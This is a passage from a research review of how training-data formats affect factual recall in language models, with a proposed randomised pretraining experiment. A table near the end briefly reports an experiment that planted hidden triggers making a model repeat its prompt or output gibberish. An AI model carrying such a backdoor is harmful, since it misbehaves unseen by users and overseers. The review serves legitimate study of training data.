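Circuits can also differ because the model gets the answer from a different source. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) compared models answering from a supplied passage with the same models answering from memory. The most important components for the two tasks overlapped little. About ten attention heads accounted for most of the effect when the answer was in the passage, compared with more than 30 when it came from memory. If an encyclopedia passage contains a hint and a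 story doesn't, a difference between their circuits may come from the hint rather than the format.

### Do models lose track of what is true?

A format could also make stored information harder to access, before the model starts to form an answer. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (October 2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a model's activations still distinguish true statements from false ones when the text looks less like the model's training data. They trained probes on ten models' activations at the last token of each statement and measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random true statement above a random false one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

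Most of the models' training data isn't public, so Haller and colleagues measured resemblance to it by perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives each token in a statement a probability of 0.1, the statement has a perplexity of 10. Less expected text has a higher perplexity. For OLMo, whose training corpus is public, the researchers also counted how often the statements' six-token sequences occurred in the corpus. Across different versions of a dataset, average perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with these counts, so perplexity is a reasonable but imperfect measure of how closely text resembles the training data.

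They made the statements less familiar by adding typos (up to five) or increasing amounts of stray punctuation, negating them, reordering the words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. On simple factual statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. The table shows the slope of AUC against perplexity for one type of probe. More negative values mean a faster decline.

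| Model | Simple factual statements | MMLU questions with answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |

Haller and colleagues call these standardised slopes. With one predictor, a fully standardised slope can't go below −1, so the values are useful for comparing models but don't directly give the loss in AUC. AUC declined sharply for Llama 70B, while the Gemma models showed little decline on simple statements and no clear decline on MMLU.

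Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so the failure is not only due to using a probe on unfamiliar text. Performance also fell when they asked the model directly whether a statement was correct, with a slope of −0.64 for Llama 8B on simple statements.

The model may still have the knowledge even when the probes do worse on altered text. The probes used only the last token, at a layer the researchers chose using the original text, and the model may represent the same information elsewhere when the text is altered. Typos and poor translations can also change a statement's meaning. With negation, the probes worked as well as before while the model's direct answers got worse, so the model still had information that it failed to use.

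Resemblance doesn't explain all of the results. Translating statements lowered AUC considerably but didn't measurably raise perplexity, and subjects with higher perplexity weren't consistently more fragile. The experiment shows that changing a statement can make its truth harder to read from a model's activations, but not that the model stores the fact separately for each format.

### Evidence for a separate answer path

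To show that a model has a separate answer path for each format, researchers should start with facts that it can recall in both. The prompts should also require the same form of answer and contain equally useful hints. For example, an encyclopedia passage and a story could both end just before the word "chemistry" in a sentence about Soken's degree. Three tests would then be informative:

1. **Transfer:** Repeat the circuit search several times in each format. With separate paths, circuits should transfer well between searches in the same format and poorly between formats.
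2. **Disabling:** Turning off the encyclopedia circuit should impair encyclopedia answers but spare story answers, and turning off the story circuit should do the reverse.
3. **Swapping:** Take the model's internal state while it retrieves Soken's degree from the encyclopedia prompt, and insert it into a story about someone else. If the story now continues with "chemistry", the two formats share the rest of the path. If the swap fails at every layer but works between two encyclopedia passages, separate paths are more likely.

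Even if all three tests suggested separate paths, they wouldn't show that the pretraining corpus caused those paths. Showing that requires training matched models on different pairings of facts and formats. If the uneven spread of facts across formats is the cause, models trained on each fact in only one format should develop separate paths more often than models trained on many facts in both.

Researchers have traced some general components to training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) estimated which training examples most influenced particular attention heads in Pythia models, including induction heads, which copy repeated patterns. Removing or adding a small share of these examples changed how the heads developed, while doing the same with random examples had no effect. Repetitive, structured text such as LaTeX and XML was especially influential. The experiments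 described earlier, which used probes on invented biographies and replaced parts of small transformers, also link training data to internal differences. But none of these studies has traced a separate answer path for a particular format to the pretraining corpus.

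## Which kinds of varied training text help

A developer who wants a model to recall facts in more formats can train it on several kinds of text. Paraphrases change the wording of a document, and genre rewrites turn it into another kind of document. Question-and-answer text presents facts as replies to questions. Varied instructions reword the requests the model is trained on without adding facts.

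### The same documents as blogs, textbooks and forum answers

Lee and colleagues compared paraphrases with genre rewrites on 36 documents that appeared after the OLMo-2 models' training data ended: 12 computer science papers, 12 US federal appeals court opinions and 12 medical case reports. Language models paraphrased each document paragraph by paragraph and also rewrote it as blog posts, textbook chapters and forum-style questions with answers.

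Lee and colleagues then continued training models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on different selections of these texts. Every selection contained the same number of tokens, so a model given genre rewrites saw the originals less often or not at all. Ordinary web text filled the rest of each batch, the group of sequences that a model processes before each parameter update.

The factual questions in the test ask about something stated in one sentence of the original, while the inference questions require combining several statements. Both kinds come in a multiple-choice version, with five worked examples in the prompt, and a cloze version, in which the model completes a statement. The cloze score is the log-probability of the correct words, so scores closer to zero are better.

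In the setting closest to ordinary pretraining, Lee and colleagues resumed training OLMo-2 7B from step 925,000 with its original data and settings. They added the documents to each of the next 100 batches of 1,024 sequences.

| Added text | Factual multiple choice (%) | Factual cloze | Inference multiple choice (%) | Inference cloze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.3 | −16.30 | 41.3 | −14.79 |
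| Originals only | 37.2 | −10.00 | 42.1 | −12.85 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5 | −10.33 | 41.7 | −12.53 |
| Originals, paraphrases and genre rewrites | 40.3 | −9.56 | 49.2 | −10.82 |
| Genre rewrites only | 42.3 | −11.99 | 50.9 | −10.62 |

Adding paraphrases raised the score on the factual multiple-choice test by 0.3 points, or about 14 of its 4,515 questions. A model trained only on genre rewrites got most of the questions wrong, but it scored 5.1 points higher than one trained on the originals, or about 230 questions, even though it never saw the text the questions came from.

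The gap was smaller in other settings. With batches of 256 sequences and no extra copies of the originals, the same model's best accuracy was 38.0% with the originals and 39.9% with genre rewrites only.

### Exact wording and content

On the factual cloze test, genre rewrites alone did worse than the originals. The difference of 1.99 in log-probability means that the right words were typically about seven times less likely:

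$$e^{-10.00-(-11.99)}=e^{1.99}\approx 7.3$$

The likely reason is that this test requires the model to produce an exact phrase, usually one from the original, and gives no credit for synonyms. When Lee and colleagues searched for these phrases, they found 70% of them in the originals but only 33% in the genre rewrites. In a multiple-choice question, the model only has to pick the right option, so it can succeed even if it learned the content in other words.

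Genre rewrites alone did best on the inference questions, which also use the cloze format, so the format itself isn't the problem. The originals and the genre rewrites each contained 51% of the answer phrases for those questions, so neither had an advantage in wording.

When Lee and colleagues trained OLMo-2 7B on one kind of rewrite at a time, the kind of document hardly affected how often the model chose the right answer in multiple-choice tests. Factual accuracy was 39.8% with forum-style questions and answers, 39.4% with textbook chapters and 38.8% with blog posts. A mixture of all three also gave 39.8%. The forum text had no clear advantage, even though it looked most like the test. Explaining the content again seems to have mattered more than the format, although the wording of the training text did matter for reproducing exact phrases.

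Training on the originals, paraphrases and genre rewrites together gave the best factual cloze score, −9.56, even though the model saw the originals less often. Lee and colleagues conclude that understanding a document more broadly helps a model memorise specific facts in it.

The inference results may overstate how much the model inferred. A search for answer phrases can't detect whether a genre rewrite already spells out the conclusion. In Lee and colleagues' illustration of their method, an inference question asks which computationally demanding quantity a training technique no longer needs to estimate. The sample forum post and textbook passage both explain why that quantity cancels out, so a model trained on them could answer from memory.

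Genre rewrites gave the 1-billion-parameter model little advantage. The benefit appeared at 7 billion parameters and grew with model size. This fits Kazdan and colleagues' finding that more capable models respond more similarly to different versions of a document. Adding genre rewrites to paraphrases also raised factual multiple-choice accuracy by 1.2 to 3.3 points in five models from other families or generations.

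The advantage doesn't seem to come from a stronger model passing on its knowledge. Lee and colleagues generated the genre rewrites with 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and the resulting factual accuracy was always between 38.5% and 40.5%, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases. The model that knew least about the subjects produced the most effective rewrites. Accuracy did rise with the amount of text generated, and more text needed fewer repetitions to fill the token budget.

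### Why studies of paraphrasing disagree

The small effect of paraphrases seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiment, where rewording alone raised accuracy from 9.7% to 41%. But an earlier experiment on a partly pretrained model also found little benefit from paraphrasing. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted 120 invented passages into the continued pretraining of OLMo. The model saw a passage ten times, 100 steps apart, either as an exact copy or as a new paraphrase each time.

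Exact copies produced a larger immediate gain, even when the test reworded the fact or combined several sentences. The model then forgot more of that gain, and by step 2,000 the two methods had reached similar levels. Chang and colleagues describe the forgetting with

$$\Delta R\approx -a\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

where $R$ is the share of the gain that the model still has, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are numbers of steps since the gain peaked, and a larger $a$ means faster forgetting. For a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on 500 billion tokens, $a$ on tests that combined sentences was 0.20 after exact copies and 0.15 after paraphrases. After 1.5 trillion tokens, however, it was 0.16 and 0.19. Paraphrases therefore didn't always slow forgetting.

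Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to batch size. In a smaller experiment with six documents and batches of 64, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the originals stopped improving on inference questions after about 20 exposures and then got sharply worse. With paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40 exposures. With batches of 256, the originals alone worked almost as well. A larger batch contains more unrelated text, which may prevent the model from overfitting to the repeated document and so make paraphrases less useful. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences, while Chang and colleagues used 2,048.

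This explanation is plausible, but the two older studies differ in other ways. Chang and colleagues showed each passage only ten times, which may be too few for overfitting to begin. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their model on biographies alone, so batches of any size contained no unrelated text.

The order of the information may also matter, as it did for Allen-Zhu and Li's model. Lee and colleagues had a language model reword one paragraph at a time, so their paraphrases mostly kept the order of the original. A forum answer or textbook chapter can reorganise the material completely.

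### What paraphrases leave out

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, reached a similar conclusion by making many more paraphrases. They wanted to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. Training on the texts themselves made the model slightly worse at answering questions about them. Paraphrases helped, but each additional batch helped less, and Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens.

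Their alternative, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. A language model lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document.
2. It writes a new text about how two or three of them relate to each other in that document, and repeats this for other pairs and triples.

A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so EntiGraph can produce many texts that each connect a different set of entities. Training on 455 million tokens of this text raised the model's accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions from 39.5% to 56.2%. Retrieving relevant passages and putting them in the prompt raised the original model's accuracy to 60.4%, so the gain from training was about 80% as large as the gain from retrieval.

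Yang and colleagues explain the difference with a simple mathematical model. Suppose that one page says a composer worked for a certain studio, and another says that the studio is in Osaka. A paraphrase of either page repeats a connection that the model has already seen. A text about the composer and Osaka states one that neither page makes directly. If training teaches a model only the connections that a text states, the share it knows after $t$ new texts is roughly

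$$K(t)\approx p+C\Big(1-\sum_k \mu_k(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the share of possible connections that the original documents state, and $C$ is the further share that chains of stated connections can supply. The formula groups these further connections by how easily a new text covers them. Group $k$ makes up a share $\mu_k$ of them, and each connection in it has a chance $a_k$ of appearing in the next text.

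If that chance were 1% for every connection, 100 texts would supply 63% of what is missing, and 200 would supply 87%. EntiGraph therefore has diminishing returns too, but they set in later. Paraphrases add nothing in this mathematical model, but they helped somewhat in the experiment, so the mathematical model underestimates how much a language model generalises.

EntiGraph's texts share a similar analytical style. Their success, along with the similar scores for blogs, textbooks and forum answers, suggests that making new connections matters more than covering many genres. However, neither experiment tests whether a model trained this way can recall the facts in a very different format, such as a bedtime story.

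The most useful connections seem to be those within the source documents themselves. Lee and colleagues replaced some paraphrases of the computer science and legal documents with textbook chapters on background knowledge or with works the documents cite. At the same token budget, these texts helped factual recall less than the paraphrases did and helped inference about as much.

### Questions and articles in fine-tuning

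*From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) compared formats directly by fine-tuning two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 on facts about real and invented people, species, companies and other subjects. Each model trained on text in one format, such as direct questions and answers, encyclopedia-style articles, or worked reasoning that used the facts. The tests covered direct questions, role play, gaps and unfinished sentences in articles, and reasoning problems. Every format had about the same amount of text per fact, and the tests included only tasks that a model could reliably solve with the facts in its prompt.

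Models usually did better when the training and test formats were similar, as the hypothesis about format predicts. However, models trained on questions and answers filled gaps in encyclopedia-style articles better than models trained on such articles. Training on articles gave no comparable advantage on direct questions. For reasoning problems, training on worked reasoning did best and question-and-answer training worked less well, though accuracy was fairly low with every kind of training text.

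One possible explanation is that the model learns to predict a fact from the text before it, not from the subject alone. A sample article about a shrub gives more than a dozen figures, including its altitude range, seed count and lifespan, and most of them follow several others. A direct question contains no such figures, so the model has to link the fact to the subject, which models did not learn to do from Allen-Zhu and Li's fixed biographies.

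Placing a fact close to its subject may matter more than using a question-and-answer form. This could explain why Lee and colleagues found no special benefit from forum answers. The posts they used averaged about 1,290 tokens, so they were more like articles than one-line replies.

Zhao and colleagues worked with small sets of facts and with models that had already learned to answer questions, and they caution that their results don't directly apply to pretraining. Accuracy also fell as they increased the number of facts from 20 to 4,000, even though they increased the training data in proportion.

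### Rewording the instructions

NVIDIA varies the instructions around existing exercises to make its Nemotron models less sensitive to prompt wording. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), early versions could gain or lose up to 15 percentage points on identical questions when the wording changed.

To create varied training prompts for Nemotron 3 Nano, developers started with 50 combinations of a handwritten introduction and an answer format. A language model then varied their tone, strictness, length and other features, and automated judges removed unsuitable results. The training mixture contained 25% standard prompts and 75% varied ones. Nemotron 3 Nano's scores varied about half as much across prompts on tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Without a matched model trained only on standard prompts, it's hard to know how much of this improvement came from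 the mixture.

This recipe, like Liu and colleagues' four-format fine-tuning, gives the model practice with requests, so it should help more when a model misreads an instruction than when it can't retrieve a fact.

Different wordings of the same training text can also push a model's parameters in opposite directions. Sadrieh measured the gradient from each wording of the same exercises while fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. For 57% of the parameters, at least two of the gradients had opposite signs, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. The wordings still agreed much more than chance would predict, since five gradients with random signs would conflict on about 94% of parameters.

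Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, deals with the conflicts one parameter at a time:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each wording and set the smallest 20% of its values to zero.
2. Add up the remaining values for the parameter to find the dominant direction.
3. Average only the values that point in that direction.

Suppose three wordings give a parameter the values 0.6, 0.3 and −0.6. The ordinary average is 0.1. The sum is positive, so Prompt-TIES leaves out the −0.6 and averages the other two values to get 0.45. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops 20% of the values at random in the first step and scales up the rest.

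Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 new ones. In the two smallest models, both methods nearly halved how much the score on an individual example varied between wordings. The methods had no such advantage in the other two models, which have 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh suspects this is because those models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. But those models were also larger, and no experiment tested the effects of size and LoRA separately.

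More consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate. On six examples where an ordinary model's answers varied most, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer to every wording in four, and one of those four answers was wrong. Among the methods that changed only how the data was arranged, shuffling all the wordings together gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models. Of the arrangements that used several wordings, putting every wording of an example in the same batch tended to work worst. Training on several wordings helped more on the tasks and wordings used in training than on new ones, so some of the advantage came from familiarity with them.

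### Documents in two languages

The texts that Lee and colleagues added are not linked to one another. A blog post and a textbook chapter may explain the same idea, but neither shows how to convert one into the other. Bilingual documents can make such links explicit. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pretraining without these documents.

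One study pretrained models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish. Some models trained on the full corpus, and others on a version without the bilingual documents, which made up about 2% of the corpus. Other models trained on a version that restored only the parallel documents, which state the same content in both languages, or only the code-switching documents, which mix languages without translating.

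Translation scores use BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The two question-answering tests pair a passage in one language with a question in another. The answer must be in the language of the question for XQuAD and in the language of the passage for MLQA.

| Bilingual documents in training | Translation (BLEU) | XQuAD (% exact answers) | MLQA (% exact answers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
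| All | 22.3 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| None | 9.8 | 27.5 | 23.2 |
| Parallel only | 20.2 | 31.7 | 22.1 |
| Code-switching only | 12.4 | 29.5 | 19.7 |

Removing bilingual documents from the training corpus reduced translation ability. Restoring the parallel documents recovered most of it, even though they made up about 14% of the bilingual documents and roughly 0.3% of the corpus. Restoring code-switching documents, which were about five times as common as parallel ones, helped much less. Neither kind had much effect on reading and reasoning test scores in each language.

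When asked to translate English into German, a model trained without bilingual documents wrote German 44% of the time, compared with 87% when the training data included them. Otherwise, it mostly repeated the English. Its German translations were also less precise. It translated "kids" as "family" in one sentence and left out "immediately" in another.

Shao and colleagues found a corresponding difference inside the models. In a middle layer, a word's closest match in the other language was its translation 69% of the time with bilingual documents in the training data and 55% without them. The same measure for whole sentences fell only from 94% to 93%. Separate text in each language was apparently enough to align general meaning, but matching individual words depended more on text that contained both languages.

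Formats may work the way languages do. A model might need examples that link the two formats to convert an encyclopedia article into a story without losing details, but it might not need them to use the same general idea in both. The comparison is imperfect because two formats in one language already share most of their vocabulary. The question-answering tests also supplied the relevant passage, so they can't show whether a model trained without bilingual documents could recall in English a fact it had read only in French.

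## Designing a controlled pretraining experiment

Shao and colleagues measured what bilingual documents contribute by training matched models with and without them. Researchers could test the hypothesis about formats in the same way, by controlling which facts appear in which kinds of document. Examining an existing model takes far fewer resources but leaves the cause uncertain.

### What corpus search and data attribution can show

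If a model's training corpus is public, researchers can search it for a fact and fill in that fact's row of the exposure table. They might find that Soken's degree appears only in encyclopedia articles and that the model can't recall it in a story. But searches can miss many mentions, since writers can phrase the same fact differently. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that a fact's frequency is hard to estimate even with full access to the data.

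Facts that appear in many formats usually concern better-known subjects and also appear more often. Even a perfect count of their appearances in the pretraining data therefore couldn't show whether variety or repetition makes them easier to recall.

Data attribution starts from an answer and estimates which training documents influenced it. Many methods use influence functions, which give a document $d$ and a question $q$ the score

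$$\tau(d,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)$$

The gradients are of the loss on the answer and the loss on the document, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. A high score means that giving the document more weight in training should make the answer more likely.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested data attribution methods on facts whose sources they knew. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as functions that always return the same value, then asked the model about them in a format absent from the training documents. For each fact with $N$ source documents, they measured the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top $N$.

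For TRAK, a widely used method, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as $N$ rose from 1 to 50. The share dropped to almost zero when Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents that copied the question's format. This is a serious weakness for studying formats, because a document could look influential merely because it resembles the question.

Part of the problem is that the usual loss gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, then

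$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big)=(1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

At $p=0.99$, the gradient on the left is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient on the right. Using log-odds gradients and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document improved the results of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Factual accuracy dropped by 40% when TRAK used log-odds gradients, compared with 8% when it used the usual ones.

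Retraining confirms that the removed documents mattered, but the hypothesis about formats concerns documents that were missing from the corpus. An influence function can estimate how a little extra text would change the finished model, but not how the model would have developed if that text had been there throughout training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the ones it should be trained on next. Finding out whether a story about Soken's degree would have helped requires writing the story and training a model on it.

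### Assigning invented facts to formats at random

Using invented facts avoids the problem of not knowing how often a model has already seen a fact. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), Gaber, Dolev and colleagues invented 2,048 facts to study transfer between languages. One is that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles.

An experiment could insert similar facts into ordinary web text in five formats: encyclopedia articles, news reports, textbook passages, forum answers and bedtime stories. Researchers would randomly assign each fact to one of six conditions, then choose its formats at random.

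| Formats per fact | Different wordings | Exposures in each format | Held-out formats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 3 |
| 3 | 100 | 33 or 34 | 2 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 1 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

Every fact in the training data appears 100 times, in passages of about 100 tokens, so the conditions have equal numbers of exposures and tokens. Behnia and colleagues similarly varied the number of templates with synthetic sequences. Another group of facts should never appear in training, so that testing the model on them shows how often it guesses correctly.

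The answers have to be hard to guess. In the invented biographies that Wei and colleagues used, a person's birthplace often indicates their nationality, so a model could answer a question about nationality without having learned it. Choosing Cultramive's product at random from a long list prevents this.

Models trained on the same number of tokens can see different amounts of unique text. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares models trained on two small corpora and includes a control with the same number of training steps. One corpus was larger, so the models trained on it still saw more unique text and repeated it less. In the format experiment, a single wording supplies only 100 unique tokens per fact, while 100 wordings supply about 10,000. A fair test of format therefore compares the five conditions with 100 wordings. The condition with one wording is a separate test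 of how much rewording helps.

The sentence that states the fact needs similar care, because Jang and colleagues found that recall can depend on the last few words before the answer. If stories and encyclopedia articles always stated the fact in different sentences, a difference in recall could come from either the sentence or the document around it. Researchers could isolate the effect of the document by drawing these sentences from the same pool for every format, although some stories would sound a little stiff.

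To test the model, researchers would give it a new passage about Cultramive in each of the five formats, ending just before the product. Every format appears equally often in the inserted text, so the model is familiar with all of them and only the pairing is new. With a completely unfamiliar format, the test would also measure whether the model can handle that format at all. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026), for example, gives each training document one of 40 output formats at random and reserves every XML template for testing, so a model could fail just because it doesn't know how to handle XML.

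### Separating format binding from difficulty

Formats may differ in how hard they are to answer in and how well they teach facts. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that rewriting web text as tables raised scores on a reading-comprehension test by 18.7 points but lowered them on a common-sense test. It warns against confusing better training text with text that merely resembles the test.

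A factorial design, which pairs every training format with every test format, can separate these effects. The invented results below are for facts that each appeared in only one format during training.

| Training format | No binding: tested in an article (%) | No binding: tested in a story (%) | Binding: tested in an article (%) | Binding: tested in a story (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encyclopedia article | 80 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
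| Bedtime story | 70 | 50 | 50 | 60 |

Without binding, facts from encyclopedia articles are still 20 points harder to recall in a story. But facts from stories are also 20 points harder to recall there, so story prompts are simply more difficult. Average accuracy is 65% whether the training and test formats match or not. With binding, it is 70% when they match and 45% when they don't. With all five formats, the same comparison becomes

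$$\Delta=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{f}\big(\text{accuracy in } f \text{ on facts from } f\;-\;\text{accuracy in } f \text{ on facts from other formats}\big)$$

Each term compares answers to the same kind of prompt, which removes differences in difficulty.

Gaber and colleagues offer another useful measure. They crossed 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in one language with the same four numbers in another and fitted a line to the model's accuracy in language A:

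$$\text{accuracy}_A=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B$$

$N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of exposures in each language. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ is the value of an exposure in language B relative to one in A. The same calculation works for formats. If each exposure in a story raises accuracy in stories by 0.4 points and each exposure in an article raises it by 0.1, an article exposure is worth 25% as much as a story exposure. The linear relationship is only an approximation, since the first exposures help more than later ones.

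Between English and Arabic, this value was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. It was about zero even between two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens, but rose to 82.7% when matching tokens in the two copies shared half of their embeddings. Formats in the same language share all their tokens, so the main barrier in that study is absent. Facts should therefore pass between formats far more easily than between English and Arabic, and any remaining loss would have another cause, such as reliance on writing style.

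### Rival explanations and their predictions

A wrong answer in a held-out format has at least four possible explanations, which predict different results elsewhere.

| Explanation | Training format | Held-out format | Held-out format with the fact in the prompt | Further prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model never learned the fact | Wrong | Wrong | Right | More exposures help in every format |
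| The model stored the fact with its format | Right | Wrong | Right | More formats per fact help, even with equal exposures |
| The model lacks the answering procedure | Right | Wrong | Wrong | All facts fail in the new format, whatever their training formats |
| The scoring is faulty | Marked right | Marked wrong | Often marked wrong | The gap closes when people mark the answers |

Supplying the fact in the prompt tests whether the model can carry out the procedure when it doesn't have to recall the fact. Researchers would begin the prompt by stating that Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles and leave everything else the same. The prompt should also state what several other companies sell, because otherwise the model could succeed by copying the only product mentioned.

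Real failures may have more than one cause. If guessing is negligible, accuracy in format $f$ is roughly

$$a_f=r_f\,s_f$$

where $r_f$ is the chance that the model recalls the fact and $s_f$ is the chance that it answers correctly once it has the fact. Accuracy with the fact in the prompt gives an estimate of $s_f$.

Suppose a model is right 76% of the time in encyclopedia articles and 36% in stories, and that supplying the fact in the prompt raises these figures to 95% and 90%. Estimated recall is then 76/95, or 80%, in articles and 36/90, or 40%, in stories. If recall in stories were also 80%, accuracy there would be 72%, so only 4 points of the 40-point gap come from the model using the fact less well in stories. This assumes that using a recalled fact is as easy as using one from the prompt, which may be wrong.

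Wei and colleagues have already run a randomised pretraining experiment with two formats. They inserted items from WinoGrande, a test of what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, either as completed sentences or as multiple-choice questions. When tested in the other format, the models were less accurate on items from the training data than on unseen items. For items inserted as multiple choice, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

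A missing procedure should affect seen and unseen items equally, so it can't explain this result. Memorising an item in one format seems to have interfered with answering it in the other. But WinoGrande tests language understanding and common sense, not recall of an arbitrary fact like Cultramive's product.

Their invented biographies are closer to the proposed experiment. After only 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied a missing detail almost perfectly when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but did much worse when the prompt gave only the name. When the biographies were repeated many times, training on paraphrases led to better accuracy on name-only prompts than training on exact copies. That result is a good reason to vary the wording within a single format before attributing an improvement to more formats.

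### How many facts, tokens and runs

The number of facts determines how small a difference the experiment can detect. For two conditions with accuracy near $p$, the number needed in each is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\;2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The usual 5% significance level gives $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) gives $z_\beta=0.84$. To detect 5 points around 50% accuracy,

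$$n=\frac{7.85\times 0.5}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}570$$

The number rises quickly for smaller differences:

| Difference to detect | Facts per condition | Tokens in six conditions (millions) | Share of a 210-billion-token run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 98 | 6 | 0.003% |
| 10 points | 390 | 23 | 0.011% |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 94 | 0.045% |
| 2 points | 9,810 | 589 | 0.28% |

Rounding up to 1,600 facts, with 100 exposures of 100 tokens each, gives

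$$6\times 1{,}600\times 100\times 100=96{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

or about 0.05% of the run. The inserted text is therefore a very small part of the cost.

Results for individual formats are less precise. Of the 1,600 one-format facts, only 320 appear in stories, while the other 1,280 appear in the other formats. The smallest difference that a comparison of these two groups on story prompts could reliably detect is about 9 points, rather than 5.

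It's harder to say in advance whether 100 exposures are enough. If the model recalls almost nothing or almost everything, differences between conditions won't show up. Gaber and colleagues chose a range of 20 to 1,000 exposures because learning was most sensitive there. A small pilot can find the number of exposures that gives accuracy near 50%. Even 1,000 exposures would use only 960 million tokens, or 0.46% of the run.

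More facts can't replace more training runs. All the facts in a model share the same initial parameters and the same order of training data, and Zhao and colleagues found that models differing only in their random seed can learn different rules. If the difference between two conditions varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\tau$, its standard error over $S$ runs is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{S}\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}+\tau^2\right)}$$

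With 1,600 facts per condition and $\tau$ of 3 points, one run has a standard error of 3.5 points. Five runs would reduce it to 1.6, while adding facts to a single run could never reduce it below 3. Each run should use a new initialisation, data order and random assignment of facts, so that an unusually easy group of facts doesn't stay in the same condition in every run.

These runs take most of the compute. Wei and colleagues needed about 1,130 GPU-hours to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and 7,620 for an 8-billion-parameter model. At those rates, five runs would take about 5,650 GPU-hours at the smaller size and 38,100 at the larger.

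### Ten experiments in one training run

Several research groups could share this cost by combining their experiments in a single training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2026) carried out ten experiments this way in *Train Once, Answer All*. They retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens, changing 3.7 billion of them (1.8%) for the experiments. Everything else matched the original model as closely as possible, including the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the original could serve as a control.

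| Experiment | Tokens changed (millions) | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented knowledge | 26 | The model answered 25% of questions correctly |
| Mathematical reasoning | 180 | Accuracy on one-step problems rose from 39.2% to 99.6% |
| Repeated benchmark questions | 106 | Accuracy rose by about 1 to 19 points |
| Secret strings in conversations | 246 | Strings of rare tokens were the easiest to detect afterwards |
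| Removed passages | 1,100 | The model still completed 74.4% of them word for word |
| Noise added to the inputs | 210 | A statistical test could detect the noise |
| Hidden triggers | 235 | Triggers made the model repeat its prompt or write gibberish |
| Replaced batches | 19 | The model soon forgot most of what it learned from each batch |
| Repeated news articles | 152 | None reported |
| Other text from the same corpus | 1,500 | None reported |

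Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and reproduced their main findings. The combined changes hardly affected the model overall. It scored 55.15% on 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments left out, compared with 55.51% for the control.

The experiment on invented knowledge used four texts, including one about a fictional Martian government, and 10,000 paraphrases of each. Every 1,000 training steps, an algorithm measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct answers. It added more paraphrases if the probability was below a rising target, and fewer if it was above. The probability ended at 0.05, below the target of 0.08.

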